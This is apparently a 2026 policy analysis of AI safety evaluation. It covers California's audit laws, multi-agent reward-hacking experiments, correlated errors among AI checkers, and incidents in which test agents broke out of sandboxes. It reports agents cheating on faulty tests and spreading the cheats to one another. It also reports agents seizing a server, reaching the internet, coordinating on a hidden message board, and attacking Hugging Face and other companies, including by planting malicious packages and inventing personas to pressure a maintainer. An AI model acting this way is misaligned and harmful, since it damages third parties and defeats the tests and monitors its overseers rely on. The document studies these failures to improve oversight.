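These forecasts are compatible with Kaplan's disclosure. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations, but as algorithms improve, a very capable model no longer needs one. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Anthropic's policy uses as an example, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. In the third year, an equally capable model would fall below the European threshold as well.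 Raising California's threshold would cover fewer ordinary large models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient, dangerous ones.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only to identify models that deserve a closer look. It proposes that regulators then examine those models with other tests, update the thresholds, and combine them with other measures. Under SB 53, by contrast, a model below the threshold gets no closer look. The legislature anticipated part of this problem, writing in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

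The act also requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, though the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A computing-power threshold suits the first two criteria, since a developer plans a training run's size before starting it, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. The public had to rely on Anthropic to learn whether its models were above the threshold.

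Kaplan's figures are a warning against replacing computing power with another measurement taken during training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on limits partly based on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss means better prediction. IT之家 reports these values, along with scores on the version of a general capability index that Anthropic uses:

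| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher. California's rule partly avoids this mistake because it counts the computing used for reinforcement learning. It could still miss a gain from a better training method that uses no extra computing. Kaplan favours combining several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors stationed inside the companies.

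### Who may audit, and what they examine

SB 53 does not require anyone outside a company to check its claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce the act. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors who could do this checking. SB 813 creates the status of *independent verification organisation* for expert auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors.

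| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | Independent verification organisation (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the status | Anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" | Nobody, but auditors can apply for it |
| What the applicant shows | Business details, certifications and the standards it uses | Expertise, proposed methods and independence |
| What it must report | To the client: the audit's scope, results and limitations | To the state, yearly: its methods, and changes in its funding or governance |
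| Original deadline for the state | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

Newsom then moved the deadlines forward in an executive order. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the registry that year.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, rather than whether a model is dangerous. The main state law on catastrophic risk is SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow the framework it wrote. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework was weak, as in the procedural review under Anthropic's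 policy.

A verification organisation needs broader skills, including expertise in assessing "the risks posed by an AI system or model" and in choosing suitable methods, which could include testing what a model can do. The unit of assessment is still a single system or model, and the law does not mention hazards that arise between companies. The Government Operations Agency, which runs the scheme, is free to include those hazards when it writes its criteria. To develop the criteria, it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers are probably best placed to identify dangerous combinations of their products.

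### What a finding is worth in court

Under SB 813, the state approves auditors but not models. The agency must state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. An auditor can write that a model met a given standard, but a company cannot truthfully advertise the model as approved by California.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. The wording refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result, so a company might try to cite an audit that found serious problems, though the claimant could presumably respond by citing the findings.

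Under an earlier version of the bill, private organisations would have certified models, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. The organisations' plans had to cover cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. Unless the presumption was limited to the hazards that the certifier had checked, a certificate could have protected a developer in a case about a different hazard. The legislature dropped the presumption before it passed the bill, which removed a strong reason for companies to volunteer for an audit.

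### Stating the scope and the auditor's confidence

AB 1405 requires auditors to write down much of what other evaluations leave unstated. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the report must give the audit's scope and objectives, its results and the evidence for them, and its limitations. The limitations include "any matters within the scope of the audit that were not assessed" and any important gaps in the auditor's access. If SecureBio's four-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model had been a covered audit, for instance, SecureBio would have had to report what it had cut. (Licensed accountants can follow their own professional standards instead, provided that their reports address the same subjects.)

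The rule is weaker for hazards outside the agreed scope. If the company and the auditor define the scope as the controls on model A, it is unclear whether the auditor must mention that nobody examined A together with model B. The auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it. AB 1405 also does not require the auditor to state how confident it is in its conclusions.

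The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, has proposed "AI Assurance Levels" to express how much confidence an audit supports. They range from audits limited in time and access to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A level would indicate how closely the auditor had examined the company, but readers would still need a separate statement of which hazards the audit covered.

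The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, is more concerned about choosing the wrong scope. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed audit system could overlook the most important ways that harm arises, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, so employers can decide that theirs do not qualify. SB 53's compute threshold could have a similar effect, although companies have less room to interpret a number.

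METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is a good example of an evaluator describing the limits of its own report. From August to October, METR's staff had extensive access to the company to assess how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers.

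METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to trust its judgment far more than was ideal. This limitation differs from the gaps in access that AB 1405 covers, because METR had seen evidence that its readers had not. Outside experts can check METR's reasoning only where the evidence is public, so the report's conclusions deserve less confidence from readers than METR may have in them.

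### The evaluator's next contract

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assembly member who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. She asked what they were avoiding saying (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

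This pressure can affect an evaluation's scope as well as its verdict. An evaluator who would never falsify a result might still agree to leave out an awkward hazard, or accept four days for work that needs twenty. The report would be accurate, but readers could not tell what the evaluator would have tested with more freedom.

The two laws deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. A verification organisation can accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Registered auditors cannot assess their own work or assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work as an employee of the company during the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the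 audit, so they could apply the day after they finish.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter that focuses instead on editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and access. The signatories want several groups to evaluate each company, with the same access as its own safety staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

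Evaluators need more than money from companies. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to an article in the California State Senate's *In The News*. For the analysis, METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. A model might overlook or excuse behaviour common to its family, so the choice of model could matter more than the free credits. But few other tools could have read the records of so many agents, and METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

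Companies also control what their employees tell evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even an evaluator with a generous contract would learn less if employees were afraid to talk to it.

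Compulsory audits would not solve all of this either. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment only serves to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. The two views are compatible if the law sets a demanding minimum, so the wording of the scope is especially important.

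The companies may write some of that wording themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body that would set qualifications for independent auditors, without government oversight, according to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relies on a report by The Information. The companies have the relevant expertise and originally wanted the federal government involved, but they would control the body that decides who is qualified to inspect them.

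### The expert group's proposals

Newsom's executive order also convened four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Their report came out on 18 November 2026, the same week California sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must meet, and outside verifiers would test models during training, development and deployment. Auditors could then measure a company against the state's standards as well as its own promises.

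To reduce conflicts of interest, the group recommends that California license verifiers and consider having officials assign them to companies, CalMatters reports. A verifier would then have less reason to please a company in the hope of being rehired. The licensing body would itself have to resist pressure, and verifiers would still depend on companies for access. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. In a statement, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers but did not commit to the proposals on auditors.

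The group also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to report more kinds of incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury or meets another part of the definition, for example because the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

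The report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to evaluate other harms later. That is plausible for institutions such as licensing and independence rules, but less so for the auditors' skills. The Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines call for experts in fields ranging from privacy to mental health, and someone who can test a model's knowledge of pathogens may know little about either.

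Two of the proposals concern how fast AI systems improve one another. One would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the other would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. With figures from every developer, California could estimate how quickly the whole industry was automating its research, even when no single company's share looked alarming.

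## Experiments in which separately tested models interact

Most of the evaluations described so far test one model or one company at a time. Anyone who uses them to judge the whole market is assuming, usually without saying so, that models which each pass alone are also safe together.

### When passing alone is enough

The inference is sound under three conditions. The models must not interact, so that each behaves the same among other models as it did in its test. The total harm must be the sum of the harms from each model, and that total must stay small. Where people rely on one model to catch another's mistakes, the models must fail independently.

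Small risks can add up even if the models never interact. If 20 models each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is at most 20 × 0.1%, or 2%.

That upper limit holds even if the models share faults. If all 20 fail under the same conditions, disasters are rarer, because the failures happen at the same time, but each disaster may be worse. Shared faults matter most when safety depends on at least one model working, as when several models check the same output.

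### Cheating that spreads between agents

Anthropic's guide to safety evaluations reduces them to one question, whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. When AI agents work in a team, other agents write part of that input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how this affects *reward hacking*, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents.

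Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

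To measure how agents behave alone, Vaid gave them the problems without teammates or any record of other agents' work. Each had a private copy of the files and up to 20 tool calls. A program flagged suspicious code. Language models then reviewed all the flagged submissions and a tenth of the rest, without being told which condition the code came from. A submission counted as cheating only if the program flagged it and a reviewing model confirmed it. By this measure, 4 of 60 lone agents, or 7%, cheated. They all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

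Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file. The file showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the file was empty. Another experiment traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When it was removed for team agents with an empty file, only 4 of 68 cheated. The cheating in the first round therefore came from the wording of the instructions, and testing a lone agent with the same wording would have revealed it.

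Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

(Luna's 44% is far above the 7% for lone agents, probably because these agents had been told how acceptance works.) By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view.

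Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission. They copied the same cheat much less often if the file marked it as rejected or left it unmarked. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But even a rejected cheat stayed in the file, where it showed agents a method that worked. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. An evaluator could correctly confirm that the reviewer catches nearly every cheat and still overestimate how much protection it gives.

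Cheating also carried over to a second problem within the same conversation. Although the file for the new problem was empty, the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem and 32% among the rest. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%).

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating was 12% after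 three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The comparison between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of causation than the table, because agents with a cheating neighbour may also have been working on problems where cheating was easier. In the experiments with planted files, agents in every condition worked on the same problems.

The study is narrower than its size suggests. Five of the six commercial models came from OpenAI, and Luna accounted for about four-fifths of the agents. The agent total also counts each agent once for each round it worked. Claude's clean record may not extend to other tasks or versions, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

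Still, the main result is a clear exception to the first condition. With the same weights and the same rule against cheating, Luna went from 7% to more than 90%. Vaid concludes that evaluators should let agents see other agents' graded work. This doesn't require running agents together, since many of the experiments tested one agent at a time with a prepared file. A developer could do the same with its own model before release, keeping the model as the unit of assessment and changing only the test conditions. However, someone must first think of what to put in the file.

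### Safe models in harmful combinations

The second condition, that harms simply add up, fails when someone uses two models for something neither could do alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with the models of the time, pairing capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker models that refused less. One pair succeeded at a harmful programming task 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. The capable model's safeguards did not fail, and it never produced anything harmful by itself.

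The result has the same form as the hypothetical example of models A and B. If the success rate with no model is zero, about 39 of the 43 percentage points are joint, and tests of each model alone would miss them. But the effect varied a lot between pairs. Another weak model succeeded about 25% of the time alone and between 24% and 31% in combination. Jones and colleagues used one language model to write the tasks and another to grade the results, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large gap in the first pair.

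These models are now obsolete, but the problem may have grown, because combinations in the experiments generally became more effective as either model improved. Jones and colleagues advised developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, since a new release from any developer could make an older model more dangerous. Neither the European Code nor California's law explicitly requires such testing.

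Researchers have since paid more attention to agents that affect one another without an attacker combining them. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of well-behaved models can still behave badly. It cites simulated markets in which separately aligned agents came to coordinate on prices above the competitive level. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a smart electricity grid in which trading agents follow one another and make prices unstable. Both papers classify possible hazards without measuring how likely they are. Vaid's experiments provide measurements, but of only one kind of behaviour.

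### How often models make the same mistake

The third condition matters because developers increasingly use models to check other models, and a second checker adds little if it misses whatever the first one missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

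Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those people may have been unsuitable, but an audit of any one firm could not detect the pattern, because every firm turned away three-quarters of applicants as intended. However, in another simulation where each firm could hire only one person, those who were hired got jobs they preferred more, on average, when all firms used the same model.

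*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on picking the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases.

These figures show what shared errors would do to a safety check. Imagine that a company blocks an output if any of three checkers objects, and that each checker misses 8% of harmful outputs, like the average error rate in the study. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three fail is

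0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000

Hossain and colleagues found that models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. If this refers to pairs, which fits the correlation they report, two given models were both wrong in 7.7 × 0.08², or about 4.9%, of cases. The majority vote was wrong in 6.7%. Adding up the three pairs counts a case where all three models fail three times, while the majority vote counts it once. Therefore

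majority wrong = 3 × (two given models wrong) − 2 × (all three wrong)

all three wrong = (3 × 4.9% − 6.7%) ÷ 2 = about 4%

| Errors of the three checkers | Chance that all three fail | Missed per 10,000 harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05% | 5 |
| Shared as in the study | about 4% | about 400 |
| Identical | 8% | 800 |

The 4% is a rough estimate from a few hundred cases, and choosing the better response is a different task from spotting a harmful one. But a company that multiplied its checkers' error rates together could underestimate the number of missed outputs almost eightyfold. The two extra checkers would halve the misses of a single checker, which is useful but much less than the company expected.

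Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives 1.4 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families and got about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

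Some apparent errors are faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was right. Models could also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them, but the correlation between leading models hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each case.

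How much models' errors overlap depends on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested three leading models as checkers of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% in research tasks and 21% in programming. If overlap means the cases two models both got wrong as a share of those either got wrong, the comparable figure for Hossain's models is about 44%. An overlap of 16% leaves much more room for one checker to catch another's mistakes, but it can still be more than chance would produce, since two models that each err independently in 10% of cases would overlap by about 5%.

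Using a different company's model also helps a little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems that two reviewers found overlapped by 52% when both were the same model and by 37–46% when they were different models. Adding weaker models can increase independence more, but it can also make the panel less accurate. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five smaller models to six leading ones. That mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A developer therefore has to measure how often its own checkers fail together, because it can't infer this from their accuracy or from which companies made them.

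### Cascades, and whether safety belongs to the model

Models also interact with ordinary software. A chatbot may have databases, filters, stored preferences and instructions from several companies between the model and the user. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) call the combined effect of such components a *cascade*.

In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service uses them to classify the situation as a crisis. The company's server supplies a crisis plan, and the language model writes a response that fits it, so a moment of stress leads to a formal report to the employer.

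A test of the language model would find nothing wrong, because the model responded appropriately to its input. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the needless report but not which component to fix. Each company can usually see and change only its own component, so it may be unclear who is responsible. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how data change between components, as well as test the model.

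The example explains how a cascade could cause harm, but Neumann and Singh do not measure how often this happens. Tracing will also get harder as agents choose their own tools while they work, because an auditor could trace one run completely and never see the same chain of components again.

In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A phishing email, for instance, can look like any other email. The harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. To avoid ever helping with phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

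The argument is strong for tasks that are harmless in most settings but weaker for content that is harmful in almost any setting, and Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children. They also limit the essay mainly to misuse and accept that testing models makes sense for problems such as wrong medical or legal advice. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

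Vaid's results support this middle position. A single accepted cheat more than doubled Luna's rate of cheating, so the surroundings clearly mattered. The model also mattered, because Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated when it saw an accepted cheat. Testing each model only on its own would have missed the effect of the surroundings, while testing only complete teams would have made the differences between models hard to isolate. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* between "upstream" hazards, such as a model's ability to evade human control, and "downstream" hazards that depend on a particular use.

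### What a wider test costs

The main argument against routinely testing models together, even if they can be dangerous together, is Anka Reuel's warning to NPR that widening a test adds sources of variance. A test of a group has all the uncertainty of a test of one model, plus more from the choice of models, the order of events and the links between the models. Reuel also says that researchers have not yet learned to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

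The formula for judges shows how much information a group test can lose. In each of Vaid's networks, 191 agents were free to act, for a total of 2,292. Agents in the same network influence one another, so their results are not independent. If the correlation between them were only 0.1, each network would be worth

191 ÷ (1 + 190 × 0.1) = 9.6 independent agents

and all 12 together would be worth about 115. This is a hypothetical correlation, but the problem is real. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks with tight clusters, and Vaid says that the experiment had little power to tell whether the difference was genuine.

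The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of models. Twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and varying the tools or instructions adds more tests. No developer could test every combination each time a competitor released a new model.

Narrow tests make it easier to say what caused a result, and they are useful for checking whether a new model shares a known hazard. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any safety evaluation measured and what claims that measurement supports. Vaid's experiment on the acceptance sentence does well by this standard, since two groups of 68 agents were enough to explain why a third of the team agents had cheated at the start. But Vaid would not have known to run that experiment without first seeing the teams cheat, which is why wide tests are also useful for discovering joint hazards.

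### How closely laboratory groups resemble real ones

Vaid's teams are much like the programming agents that companies use. In both, many copies of a model work on shared code, and automatic tests accept or reject each change. Vaid also used models that developers had already released, without training them to misbehave.

In other ways, the experiments made cheating more likely than in ordinary work. Every problem had a test that honest code could not pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Just seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. Honest code can presumably pass most tests in a real project, so agents would have less reason to cheat. A company might also have hidden tests or human reviewers that stop a cheat from being accepted.

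The laboratory tasks lasted only a few rounds, but a company's agents may work for weeks with a shared memory. If each task had an independent 1% chance of producing a first cheat, the chance of at least one in 100 tasks would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After the first cheat, how quickly cheating spreads would matter more than how often it starts.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. NPR reports that OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models while the models believe nobody is watching. Vaid took the problems from a public benchmark, so some agents might have recognised them. If that made them more honest, the danger is greater than the experiments showed.

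The biggest gap is in evidence about how competing products interact. Vaid's live teams and networks all ran on Luna, so they show how copies of one model influence one another. The other models read prepared files instead of working in live teams. A developer could investigate most of what Vaid found on its own, but harm that arises between two companies' agents is harder to study because neither company controls both sides. Agents have acted together outside the laboratory, as in the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, but those agents also came from a single developer. Vaid calls for research on how often a first cheat arises in groups that companies have deployed, and much of the evidence would be in those companies' records.

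## The 2026 security tests that harmed outside companies

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and METR each published a report on how OpenAI's agents had acted together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to measure the full extent of the models' hacking ability. It relied on isolated machines to keep the agents off the internet.

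### From a test to an attack on Hugging Face

The agents installed software from a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on the server in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the server but advised that the run could continue. A week later the server failed, and OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet through another flaw.

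They also set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in five days, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 10 and 13 July, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports that Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions.

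Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents attacking its computers. The attack on OpenAI did not contribute to the one on Hugging Face, so without it OpenAI might have taken longer to learn of its agents' involvement.

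### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the three incidents found in that search. A later search turned up a fourth, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside supplier. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

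| Claude model | What it did to outsiders | Whether it stopped by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Took administrator control of a machine and viewed one person's personal information | No |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems | No, and it kept calling the internet a simulation |
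| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |

Of the organisations in the July disclosure, the two that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed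 unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

### The hazard that nobody put in scope

Developers run these tests to learn what a model could do in the wrong hands and which safeguards it needs before release. They therefore focused on risks from the finished product and gave much less attention to harm that the test itself might do to outsiders. Anthropic concedes that an exercise can look low-risk because its targets are fictional. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable when testing earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

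The tests were in one respect more dangerous than the products, because the models ran without their usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software customers get.

Faulty tasks added to the danger. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in Anthropic's January incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and then tried eight times to abandon the task. OpenAI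 attributes the ExploitGym incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that included impossible tasks. Within seven months, however, three organisations gave agents tasks that were or seemed impossible, which suggests that this factor was not rare.

A developer that runs a test many thousands of times needs to consider the combined risk of all the runs. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone who watched 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

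Developers can still have good reason to run such tests, since a test that leads to better safeguards may prevent more harm than it causes. But this one harmed Hugging Face without its consent.

### Four causes of one break-in

The Mythos 5 incident shows how hard it can be to say who caused such harm. The exercise included a document that told a fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist. Mythos 5 registered the name on PyPI, the real public library of Python software, and uploaded a package with hidden malicious code. PyPI removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it, including a security company's malware scanner. The code stole the scanner's credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

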